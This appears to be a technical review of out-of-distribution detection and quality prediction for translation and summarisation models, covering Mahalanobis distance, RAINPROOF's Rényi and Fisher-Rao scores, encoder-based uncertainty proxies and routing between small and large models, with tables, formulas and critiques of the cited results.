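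The Movie Reviews model produces an inversion as severe as the French one. On XSum articles, sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.23, while MD separates the two datasets perfectly. Copying could contribute, but the paper includes no summaries that would show it. Another likely cause is that the consensus of several critics is hard to predict even on familiar input. The model's ROUGE-2 score, based on shared two-word sequences, is only 0.113 on its own test data, the lowest of the four models. If its in-domain summaries have low probabilities, ordinary text from another source can easily get higher ones. Sequence probability does detect shuffled reviews, with an AUROC of 0.99.

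The MD scores are near-perfect partly because the tests are easy. The inputs differ in kind and often in length, averaging 973 tokens for the film reviews, 455 for XSum, 217 for the debates and 166 for the emails. None of the combinations resembles the shift from BBC to CNN news, where plain MD on the encoder states did much worse in Ren and colleagues' tests. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test relative MD, so the comparison does not show how much background data would have helped on the harder translation sets.

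### What the distance costs

The timings come from the English-German model, with shuffled sentences as the OOD data.

| Method | Running the model (seconds) | Computing the score (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 834.1 | 0.0 | 834.1 |
| BLEUVar | 4,053.0 | 57.1 | 4,110.1 |
| Five-model ensemble | 9,532.9 | 0.0 | 9,532.9 |
| Encoder MD | 150.3 | 2.0 | 152.3 |
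| Encoder RDE | 150.3 | 14.6 | 164.9 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues say the density methods add 18–20% to the inference time of a single model, which is the methods' total time (151 to 170 seconds) divided by the 834 seconds of ordinary beam search. Nearly all of the added time goes to a separate pass through the model to extract the embeddings. A service that ran beam search and then this pass would need about 986 seconds for both translation and screening.

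A service that keeps the encoder states from its normal run can skip the separate pass. Encoder MD then adds only the 2 seconds needed to compute the score, about 0.2% of the beam search time.

The ensemble took 9,533 seconds, 11.4 times as long as one model. Five runs of beam search would take about 4,170 seconds, so the number of models accounts for less than half of the ensemble's time. A faster implementation might narrow the gap, but an ensemble that runs all five models in full would still take several times as long as a single model. It also requires training and storing five models of 611 million parameters each instead of one.

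### Which hidden states to average

The distance depends on how the detector turns many hidden states into one vector. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared taking the mean over tokens with taking the maximum in each coordinate. They also compared the last layer with an average over all layers. The table gives the AUROC of MD for each choice.

| Embedding | English-Russian: LibriSpeech | English-Russian: Reddit | English-German: LibriSpeech | English-German: Reddit |
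|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, mean, last layer | 0.86 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Encoder, maximum, last layer | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Encoder, mean, all layers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Encoder, maximum, all layers | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Decoder, mean, last layer | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Decoder, maximum, last layer | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Decoder, mean, all layers | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
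| Decoder, maximum, all layers | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The mean of the last encoder layer is the safest choice, although averaging all layers does slightly better on Reddit for the English-Russian model. The maximum is unreliable. Taken over all encoder layers, the maximum detects LibriSpeech almost perfectly for one model (0.98) but ranks it as far more familiar than in-domain text for the other (0.13). This may be because the maximum partly depends on the number of tokens, since a longer text gives each coordinate more chances to reach a high value.

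The experiment compared the last layer only with an average of all layers, so a single middle layer might still do better. In text classifiers, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) found that the last layer is rarely the best, but that the best layer changes with the dataset. It computed a separate score at each layer and combined the scores, instead of averaging the vectors. For MD, the last layer alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.92. A plain average of the scores lowered this to 0.74, while an isolation forest, an algorithm that learns which patterns of scores are normal, raised it to 0.94.

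## Using only next-token probabilities: RAINPROOF

Mahalanobis distance (MD) requires a model's hidden states, which users of a commercial translation service usually cannot see. Darrin and colleagues designed RAINPROOF for users who receive only the next-token probabilities. They released it in 2022 and presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in December 2023. One version scores an output without reference data, and the other compares the output with those for in-domain inputs. The first version detected foreign-language inputs better than MD did. In the main test of translation quality, however, the plain likelihood of the output worked slightly better than either version.

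RAINPROOF's score depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step, including the improbable ones, so an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens is not enough. The version in the public library LM-Polygraph, adapted from the original code (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg*), works only with models that the user can run with full access.

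### Distance from the uniform distribution

The uniform distribution $u$ gives each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/|V|$. A model with no idea which token comes next would produce this distribution. The first version of RAINPROOF measures how far each next-token distribution $p_t$ lies from $u$, and averages the result over the $T$ output tokens:

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{I}(p_t\,\|\,u)$$

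Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions. Darrin and colleagues tried two such measures. The Rényi divergence has an adjustable parameter $\alpha$, which is positive and not equal to 1:

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{v\in V}p(v)^\alpha\,q(v)^{1-\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the better-known Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. The Fisher-Rao distance treats distributions as points on a curved surface and measures the shortest path between them along that surface:

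$$\text{FR}(p,q)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sum_{v\in V}\sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no token in common.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, so $u$ is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The table compares a confident distribution and an uncertain one with $u$.

| Next-token distribution | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, α = 0.5 | Fisher-Rao distance |
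|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, the Rényi divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance both depend only on the sum of $\sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)}$, so they rank individual distributions in the same order. Their averages over steps can still rank whole outputs differently, because the Fisher-Rao distance is at most 1 at each step, while the Rényi divergence can be much larger at a very confident step.

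The Rényi score is closely related to token entropy. When the second distribution is uniform, the divergence simplifies to

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,u)=\log|V|-H_\alpha(p),\qquad H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_{v\in V}p(v)^\alpha$$

where $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy. The first term is the same for every input, so only the entropy affects the ranking. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $H_\alpha$ becomes ordinary entropy. For the confident distribution in the table, this gives $\log 4-0.17=1.39-0.17=1.22$.

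The first version of RAINPROOF is therefore an entropy score that gives improbable tokens a different weight. Darrin and colleagues compared it with energy, maximum softmax probability and likelihood, but not with ordinary entropy, so their results do not show how much the new weighting improves detection.

### Alpha and the temperature

A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the many improbable tokens in the tail of the distribution. The two distributions in the next table have the same top probability, but the first spreads the remaining 0.03 over three tokens, while the second puts it all on one.

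| α | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.03, 0, 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 1 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With $\alpha$ near 1, the score hardly distinguishes the two. At $\alpha = 0$, it depends only on how many tokens have a probability above zero, and since softmax gives every token a positive probability, every output would get the same score. Useful values of $\alpha$ are small but positive.

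The score also depends on a temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which changes (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) to about (0.77, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08). A user who receives only probabilities can therefore still apply the temperature.

Darrin and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.5 with a temperature of 2. They found the Rényi score more stable across temperatures and datasets than the energy and maximum softmax scores. This stability matters because an operator cannot choose a new temperature for each kind of unfamiliar input.

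### Does a high score mean confidence or uncertainty?

The printed formula does not match its explanation. In the four-token example, the confident distribution gets the higher score. But Darrin and colleagues describe the score as the model's average uncertainty and flag an input when the score exceeds a threshold. If used as printed, the formula would flag the inputs the model translates most confidently.

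The adapted code does not resolve this, because the value it computes rises with confidence, as in the printed formula, while the accompanying description in LM-Polygraph says higher values mean more uncertainty. The code also subtracts $\log|V|$ where the formula adds it, but this shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking does not change.

The paper's appendix has better evidence, because it reports the effect of filtering a test set with each score. The maximum softmax score is printed there without a minus sign, so it rises with confidence. Filtering Spanish medical text with it removed 86% of the sentences, and the average BLEU of the rest fell from 59.4 to 41.5. This would happen if the filter removed the confident translations, which tend to be good. Filtering with the Rényi score removed 20% of the same sentences and raised the average BLEU of the rest to 64.1, so it evidently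 removed uncertain translations instead.

The correlations with quality also support this reading. On in-domain text, the Rényi score correlates with BLEU at −0.27, so higher scores tend to go with worse translations. Darrin and colleagues most likely reversed the printed sign in the filtering experiments, so that a high score there means next-token distributions close to uniform.

Some of the detection results seem to use the other sign. For a German model with news as in-domain data and medical text as OOD data, the Rényi score has a published AUROC of 0.86. In the filtering experiment on the same pair, the threshold that removed 20% of the news removed only 7% of the medical text. A single ranking cannot produce both results, because at most 7% of the medical sentences can outscore any of the top 20% of the news, so the AUROC cannot exceed $0.2\times 0.07+0.8\times 1\approx 0.81$. The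 energy score has the same discrepancy. Its AUROC is 0.83, but filtering removed only 9% of the medical text.

Darrin and colleagues may have used different signs or settings in the two experiments. The model translates this medical text much better than the news, so it is probably more confident on the medical text, and a detector would have to flag *low* uncertainty to find it. The best sign would then depend on the kind of shift, as it does for perplexity.

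### Comparing outputs with those for training inputs

The second version replaces the uniform distribution with examples of normal behaviour. It takes four steps:

1. Generate an output for each of $N$ in-domain reference inputs, and average its next-token distributions to get one distribution per output, $r_1,\dots,r_N$.
2. Do the same for a new input $x$, which gives $\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$.
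3. Compute the divergence from each reference average and keep the smallest:

$$a^*(x)=\min_{1\le i\le N}\mathcal{I}\big(r_i\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big)$$

4. Flag the input if $a^*(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

Finding the closest member of a set in this way is called information projection. The sign is unambiguous here, since a high score means that no reference output resembles the new one.

The averaged distribution is like a soft word count, recording how much probability the model gave each token over the whole output. Suppose the reference averages are $r_1=(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $r_2=(0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$. The table gives the KL divergences for two new outputs.

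| New average | From $r_1$ | From $r_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The second output contains the same four probabilities as $r_1$ in a different order, so the two have the same entropy. If each output were one token long, the first version of RAINPROOF would give them the same score. The projection separates them because their most probable tokens differ.

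However, averaging discards the uncertainty at individual steps. With a two-token vocabulary, a model that is certain of the first token at one step and of the second at the next has the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as a model that is completely undecided at both steps. Darrin and colleagues also tried measuring the distance from these averages to the uniform distribution, but this neither detected OOD inputs nor improved translation quality. They suspect the lost step-by-step uncertainty was essential.

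In tests on dialogue data, the projection worked best with $\alpha$ close to 0. Enlarging the reference set beyond about 1,200 examples made little difference. With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, storing 1,200 averages as 32-bit numbers takes about 290 megabytes.

The closest reference can also help an operator check a decision. The Spanish model left the Catalan sentence "Ahir a la nit vàrem treballar fins a les deu" (last night we worked until ten) untranslated. The sentence's closest reference was "Dar gato por liebre", a Spanish idiom for swindling someone, with a score of 1.23. The model did better on "Austràlia no és Àustria", which it translated as "Austràlia is not Austria". The closest reference was "La vida no es fácil" (life is not easy), which has similar grammar, with a score of 0.82. The few printed examples are not enough to show how often such matches would be useful.

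The second version, the projection, is also slower. It takes 90 milliseconds per input, compared with about 2 for the Rényi score without references, 3 for MD and 0.1 for maximum softmax probability. The published timings list no preparation time for the projection, although it requires a translation of every reference input. All of these times exclude generating the new output, which both versions of RAINPROOF need and MD on encoder states does not.

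### Detection results on LOFTER

Darrin and colleagues built a benchmark called LOFTER to test the method on foreign languages and unfamiliar subjects. For translation, they used the Helsinki models, a family of small public models that each translate one language pair.

In the language shifts, the Spanish model received Catalan, Portuguese and French, the German model received Dutch and French, and the Dutch model received Afrikaans. In the domain shifts, the in-domain data were news or Tatoeba, a collection of everyday example sentences. The OOD data were parliamentary proceedings or texts from the European Medicines Agency. Most of the test sets contain 3,000 sentences.

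The table gives the average results, with FPR95 as the share of in-domain inputs wrongly flagged.

| Score | Language shifts: AUROC | Language shifts: FPR95 | Domain shifts: AUROC | Domain shifts: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reference data* | | | | |
| Rényi | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
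| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| COMET | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| *With reference data* | | | | |
| Rényi projection | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Fisher-Rao projection | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| MD | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Rényi score without references performs best on language shifts. The projection does slightly better on domain shifts, but it would have to reject half of the ordinary text to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text. In a test on a chatbot fine-tuned on customer-service conversations, the Rényi score reached an AUROC of 0.79 on other kinds of dialogue, compared with 0.84 for MD and 0.86 for the projection.

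The results for the individual language pairs vary widely.

| Model and OOD language | Rényi | Energy | Likelihood | Rényi projection | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German model, Dutch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| German model, French | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Spanish model, French | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Spanish model, Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
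| Spanish model, Catalan | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Dutch model, Afrikaans | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Every probability score except likelihood easily detects French and Dutch. The Rényi score has its clearest advantage on Catalan and Portuguese, which resemble Spanish.

The individual results for MD do not match the summary. Its AUROC averages 0.81 over the six pairs, compared with 0.92 in the summary, and its FPR95 averages 0.53, twice the published 0.26. The averages for the Rényi, energy and likelihood scores match the summary to within 0.01. If the individual results are correct, MD was much worse at detecting foreign languages than the summary suggests.

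The results on Catalan are good, even though similar scores failed on the mBART model because it confidently copied foreign input. The Helsinki model also copied some Catalan sentences, but it often mixed the languages. For example, it turned "A Londres hi han molts parcs bonics" (there are many beautiful parks in London) into "To London hi han molts parcs bonics". An uncertainty score may work here because the model spreads its probabilities between copying and translating each word.

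The domain-shift average of 0.85 is less reliable, because the German medical result in it appears to use the opposite sign from the filtering experiment. With the filtering thresholds, the Rényi score caught 54% of Spanish and 38% of German parliamentary sentences. It caught only 20% of Spanish medical sentences, about the same as the 18% of in-domain sentences it removed by mistake, so it cannot detect medical text with the sign used for filtering.

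### Translation quality after filtering

Darrin and colleagues argue that a detector should also be judged by its effect on the translations users receive. For each score, they set the threshold to remove about 20% of in-domain inputs and measured the average BLEU of the remaining translations. This tests only one point on the abstention curve.

| Score used for filtering | In-domain BLEU | OOD BLEU | Overall BLEU | Overall gain | Share of all inputs removed |
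|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 30.8 | 48.1 | – | 0% |
| Likelihood | 58.1 | 35.0 | 55.3 | +7.2 | 25.5% |
| Fisher-Rao | 57.1 | 34.7 | 54.9 | +6.7 | 24.9% |
| Rényi | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 | +6.7 | 31.8% |
| Energy | 56.7 | 31.9 | 52.1 | +3.9 | 22.7% |
| Rényi projection | 53.9 | 31.1 | 51.0 | +2.8 | 32.0% |
| MD | 53.7 | 31.9 | 50.4 | +2.2 | 33.5% |
| COMET | 54.7 | 32.6 | 49.2 | +1.1 | 20.5% |
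| Maximum softmax probability | 52.2 | 26.7 | 46.5 | −1.7 | 25.8% |

The Rényi score removes the most OOD inputs, 62% compared with 44% for likelihood, and the OOD translations it keeps are the best. Darrin and colleagues conclude that it offers the best combination of detection and translation quality. But likelihood gives the largest overall gain in quality while removing fewer inputs, so an operator who cares only about the average quality of the remaining translations would choose likelihood here.

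Two details may have improved likelihood's results. Darrin and colleagues gave the translation model extra fine-tuning for this score alone, to make it a strong baseline. The printed formula also sums the negative log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer outputs tend to get higher scores. Long sentences are often harder to translate, so removing them could raise average translation quality whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

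MD barely changes quality within either group, adding 0.0 to in-domain BLEU and 1.1 to OOD BLEU. Most of its overall gain comes from removing more of the group with worse translations.

Removing OOD inputs raises overall BLEU only if their translations are worse than the rest. Under language shift, BLEU is 60.5 on in-domain text and 18.3 on OOD text. Under domain shift the gap is small, 46.9 against 43.3, and when MD removed 63% of the OOD inputs, overall BLEU fell by 0.7.

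Most of this loss comes from the German model with news as in-domain data. Its BLEU was 34.1 on news and 52.2 on medical text, so the out-of-domain text was much easier for it. MD removed 81% of the medical sentences, and overall BLEU fell by 5.3. On Spanish medical text, which the model translated about as well as everyday sentences, MD removed 96% of the inputs and BLEU rose by 0.1.

The labels are part of the problem, as they were for the legal translations that RMD scored as familiar. The Helsinki models were trained on OPUS, the public collection of translations that also supplies the medical and parliamentary test sets, so they may have seen a lot of similar text. MD used the everyday sentences or news as its reference, so it could only detect differences from those.

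The next table separates the two kinds of shift and adds a stricter test, in which the threshold removes only 1% of in-domain inputs. The numbers are changes in overall BLEU.

| Score | Domain shift, 20% removed | Language shift, 20% removed | Domain shift, 1% removed | Language shift, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi | +1.9 | +11.5 | +0.5 | +5.4 |
| Fisher-Rao | +3.8 | +9.6 | +0.4 | +5.9 |
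| Likelihood | +4.7 | +9.6 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Energy | +2.8 | +5.1 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| MD | −0.7 | +5.2 | −0.7 | +1.4 |

The 1% setting is more realistic for a service that mostly receives ordinary text, since few operators would accept losing a fifth of it. RAINPROOF looks better at this setting. Under language shift, the Rényi and Fisher-Rao scores gain more than twice as much BLEU as likelihood does, because they detect 35% and 37% of the foreign sentences while likelihood detects 18%. Under domain shift, no score improves BLEU by more than half a point.

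Under domain shift, likelihood correlates more strongly with BLEU than the Rényi score does, which helps explain why likelihood does best at 20%. Its correlation is 0.45 on in-domain text and 0.49 on OOD text. The Rényi score's correlations are also in the useful direction, at 0.22 and 0.09.

Darrin and colleagues object that likelihood is misleading on OOD inputs because high likelihood goes with worse translations there, but this depends on the quality measure. Over all their shifts, the correlation between likelihood and quality is −0.23 with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of an output with those of a reference translation, but 0.06 with BLEU and 0.23 with COMET.

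The appendix also suggests that the Rényi score used different settings for different test pairs. The threshold depends only on in-domain data, so filtering the Spanish everyday sentences should leave the same in-domain BLEU whatever the OOD set. This is true of likelihood, energy and MD. With the Rényi score, however, in-domain BLEU is 62.4 in the Portuguese test and 64.8 in the parliamentary test, although each threshold removes 20% of the same set of sentences. A change in $\alpha$ or the temperature would explain this.

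In these results, the Rényi score gains an average of 8.4 BLEU across the seven pairs, compared with 6.8 for likelihood. Its gain in the summary is smaller, perhaps because the summary uses one setting throughout. An operator has no OOD examples to tune the score on for each shift, so the summary's lower figures are the safer guide.

### BLOOMZ and other large models

Each Helsinki model translates one language pair, so it is easy to find inputs it should not receive. Darrin and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. BLOOMZ is decoder-only, so it has no separate encoder and generates its answer as a continuation of the prompt. The researchers asked it to translate Tatoeba sentences into English and used German as the OOD language, because the developers had not specifically trained the underlying model on German.

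| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi projection | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Fisher-Rao projection | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MD | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rényi | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Likelihood | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without reference data, every score performs little better than guessing. The projections do better but are far from usable, since a threshold that caught 95% of the German sentences would also reject at least 80% of the others. The model's training text may have included some German by accident, which would make the sentences more familiar to it than their label implies. Operators with access to the model's internals can also use token embeddings, as Hofmann and colleagues did in 2026.

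Darrin and colleagues also gave German sentences to a large model that Facebook had entered in the 2019 WMT contest for translating Russian. The Rényi score reached an AUROC of 0.72 and the projection 0.74, against 0.62 for MD and 0.47 for likelihood. Both versions of RAINPROOF still did better than MD and likelihood, but much worse than they had on the Helsinki language shifts.

The ranking changed again on NLLB, a translation model that covers very many languages. NLLB requires the user to state the source language, and in this test the sentences were in a different language. Likelihood detected these best, with an AUROC of 0.80, while the Rényi score reached 0.57 and the Fisher-Rao score 0.50. Darrin and colleagues explain that the model knows these languages, so the inputs contradict the language setting without being truly OOD.

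## Scoring an input before any output is generated

RAINPROOF and the ensemble scores need a generated output, so a service must generate a full translation even if it then withholds it. In *Who Needs Decoders?*, Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict an ensemble's uncertainty score from the encoder's hidden states alone. They call it a non-autoregressive proxy because it skips token-by-token (autoregressive) generation. In their translation tests, the proxy detected unfamiliar text better than the ensemble did and took less than 1% as long.

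### How the proxy learns an uncertainty score

Training uses in-domain sentence pairs and takes four steps:

1. Run the translation model on a source sentence, but feed the human reference translation to the decoder in place of generated tokens. Each next-token distribution then follows a correct beginning. The decoder can process all the reference tokens in parallel, so this step needs no beam search.
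2. Compute an uncertainty score from these distributions. It can be the entropy of a single model or the mutual information of an ensemble.
3. Run the encoder alone and pool its hidden states into one vector. The pooling is either a plain average or an attention layer that learns how much each token should count.
4. Train a three-layer network to predict the score from this vector, with the encoder's weights frozen.

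Fathullah and colleagues ended the first layer of the network with a softmax to give the network "virtual" probabilities, because entropy and mutual information are functions of probabilities.

A detector only has to put inputs in the right order, so the training loss compares ranks. For a batch of $n$ sentences with target scores $s_i$, predictions $\hat s_i$ and ranks $r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\Big(1-\frac{6\sum_i\big(r(s_i)-r(\hat s_i)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}\Big)$$

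The expression in the large brackets is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose an ensemble gives four sentences scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and the proxy predicts 3, 8, 6 and 9. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is $1-12/60=0.8$ and the loss is −0.8. Predictions of 3, 6, 8 and 9 would reach the minimum loss of −1, although none is close to the ensemble's scores. Fathullah and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the ranks because exact ranks change in jumps and provide no gradient for training.

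The proxy is post-hoc because the translation model's weights never change, but it takes more preparation than a distance score. The largest version has about 21 million weights to train. Mutual information also requires an ensemble, here three fine-tuned models, which the operator can delete after computing the training scores.

### Detection results

The generator was T5 Large, a pre-trained encoder-decoder model. It was fine-tuned on the English-German part of IWSLT 2017, a collection of translated talks. The table gives the AUROC for the three-model ensemble, the proxy and a distilled model, which is a single T5 Large trained to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. The ensemble and the distilled model generate translations with beam search before scoring.

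| OOD set | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information | Distilled, entropy | Distilled, mutual information | Proxy, entropy | Proxy, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News 2019 | 0.531 | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.557 | 0.534 | 0.705 |
| News 2020 | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.540 | 0.612 | 0.532 | 0.781 |
| Medical, dev | 0.518 | 0.672 | 0.572 | 0.634 | 0.511 | 0.779 |
| Medical, test | 0.538 | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.634 | 0.549 | 0.812 |
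| Reddit | 0.722 | 0.644 | 0.720 | 0.619 | 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Kyoto Wikipedia articles | 0.338 | 0.470 | 0.358 | 0.408 | 0.348 | 0.547 |

With mutual information, the proxy scores 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the ensemble on all six sets. The figures are averages of three runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the lead is larger than the noise. On the Kyoto articles, however, the proxy is barely better than guessing. Fathullah and colleagues also tried the model's confidence in the whole sentence, which scored 0.36 to 0.43 for the ensemble and 0.50 to 0.56 for the proxy on news and medical text.

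The proxy scored the 8,079 test sentences of IWSLT 2017 in 17.9 seconds. T5 Large took 826.6 seconds with 12 beams, about 46 times as long as the proxy, and three such models run in sequence would take about 138 times as long as the proxy. With greedy decoding, T5 Large took 313.7 seconds, or 17.5 times as long.

These savings apply only to inputs that the service doesn't translate. For inputs it does translate, the proxy adds at most about 2% to the beam search time, and less if the service reuses the encoder states.

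Encoder MD and the proxy both need a single pass through the encoder, so they take nearly the same compute to run. The proxy's network adds about 21 million multiplications per text, which is more than MD adds but far fewer than the encoder pass requires. MD is much simpler to prepare because it needs no reference translations or ensemble. Fathullah and colleagues did not include a distance score in their comparison, so it is unclear whether the proxy's extra preparation improves detection.

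### Why the proxy can beat its teacher

Fathullah and colleagues suggest that the ensemble suffers from errors that build up during decoding. Once a translation has gone wrong, the ensemble's uncertainty reflects the bad translation as much as the unfamiliar input. The proxy was trained on scores computed on reference translations, so it estimates how uncertain the ensemble would be if the translation so far were correct.

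The copying experiment by Malinin and Gales supports this, since total uncertainty detected German input only when the decoder received the correct translation.

But the explanation does not fit the entropy results. Bad decoding should degrade entropy too, yet the proxy trained on entropy is never more than 0.024 better than the ensemble's own entropy. The proxy also matches the ensemble only loosely. On in-domain test sentences, its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.556 with the ensemble's mutual information on the references. The distilled model is a much worse detector, although its correlation is almost the same, at 0.551.

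The small network's design strongly affects detection. With softmax, the average AUROC over the six sets is 0.723. When Fathullah and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the average fell to 0.463. Both networks were trained only on in-domain sentences, so their scores for other text are extrapolations, and an operator without OOD examples could not tell which network to trust. Replacing the rank loss with ordinary squared error had a much smaller effect, lowering the average to 0.702.

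Much of the signal seems to come from the source text. Fathullah and colleagues replaced the T5 encoder with RoBERTa Base, a general-purpose encoder that is not part of the translation model. The average AUROC was 0.701, still well above the ensemble's 0.614, and scoring took only 4.3 seconds. An operator who cannot read a generator's hidden states could therefore use a proxy, as long as someone can supply the training scores.

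A modified loss improved the average further. It rewards correlation with knowledge uncertainty, $s_k$, and penalises correlation with data uncertainty, $s_d$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\rho(\hat s,s_k)+\lambda\,\big|\rho(\hat s,s_d)\big|$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, evidently by mistake, because a minus would reward the correlation the term is meant to remove. With $\lambda=1$, the average AUROC rose to 0.786. AUROC rose from 0.547 to 0.765 on the Kyoto articles but fell from 0.714 to 0.573 on Reddit. Here too, choosing $\lambda$ requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive.

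### Predicting quality instead of uncertainty

Even with good detection, the service can reject inputs that the model translates well. The proxy detects the medical test set best, but T5 Large translates that set slightly better than in-domain talks, with BERTScores of 70.3 and 68.6 out of 100, respectively.

Fathullah and colleagues therefore also trained proxies to predict BERTScore directly. The model must first translate the whole training set once, so that each output can be compared with its reference. The best proxy's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.420 with actual BERTScore across two in-domain and four OOD sets. The entropy of T5's output reached 0.413, so the proxy is about as accurate without needing a translation of the input it scores.

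Input RMD, by contrast, had almost no correlation with summary quality within a single dataset. Evidently, an input can contain information about summary quality that its distance from the training data does not capture. Extracting that information requires quality labels, which distance scores do not need.

*PreQuEL* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2022) had already predicted human ratings of translations from the source sentence alone. For Estonian-English, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.602 with the ratings, compared with 0.767 for a similar model that also used the translation. For English-German, the figures were 0.336 and 0.381, after extra training on automatically scored translations. A predictor trained on one translation system's scores worked nearly as well on another's, which is further evidence that such predictors mostly learn what makes a source text difficult.

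*PreSumm* (Koniaev, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) did the same for summaries. It used summaries from 28 summarisers, which human annotators had scored by the share of the reference summary's facts each one contained. A network that read only the document predicted the average score with a Kendall correlation of 0.321. With a frozen encoder, as in the proxy, the correlation was 0.279.

Koniaev and colleagues ranked test documents from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum together, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the datasets. They also tested the network on six other news collections separately, and the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.40. Each collection had only 20 to 48 topics, so the lowest correlations could be due to chance.

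A simulated service used the predictions to choose which PEGASUS summaries to replace with manual ones, which were counted as perfect. Replacing 10% of the summaries gave an average score of 0.423, compared with 0.394 when the summaries were chosen at random. Choosing the documents with the most named entities gave 0.416, so this simple rule achieved most of the gain over random choice.

Automatic quality labels can also make source-only prediction look better than it is. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) tested two neural predictors on about 6,000 English sentences, each with nine French translations. The predictors had Kendall correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 with COMET scores, but their correlations with the amount of editing the translations needed were only 0.05 to 0.16 in absolute value.

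Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the predictors and COMET share a bias because they use related networks and probably overlapping training data. COMET may also have learned to give long sentences lower scores. A proxy trained on BERTScore could learn its biases in the same way.

### Choosing between a small and a large model

A service with two models can use input-only scores to send each text to one of them, which researchers call routing. The obvious rule is to send the hardest inputs to the large model, but Fathullah and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong:

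| Input | Small model's BERTScore | Large model's BERTScore | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

B is harder for both models. If the large model takes B and the small one takes A, the average quality is 0.55. The opposite choice gives 0.70. In general, if $z=1$ when an input goes to the large model and 0 otherwise, the expected quality is

$$E[z\,q_{\text{large}}+(1-z)\,q_{\text{small}}]=E[q_{\text{small}}]+E[z\,(q_{\text{large}}-q_{\text{small}})]$$

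The first term does not depend on the routing, so a service with a fixed budget for the large model should send that model the inputs with the largest expected gain.

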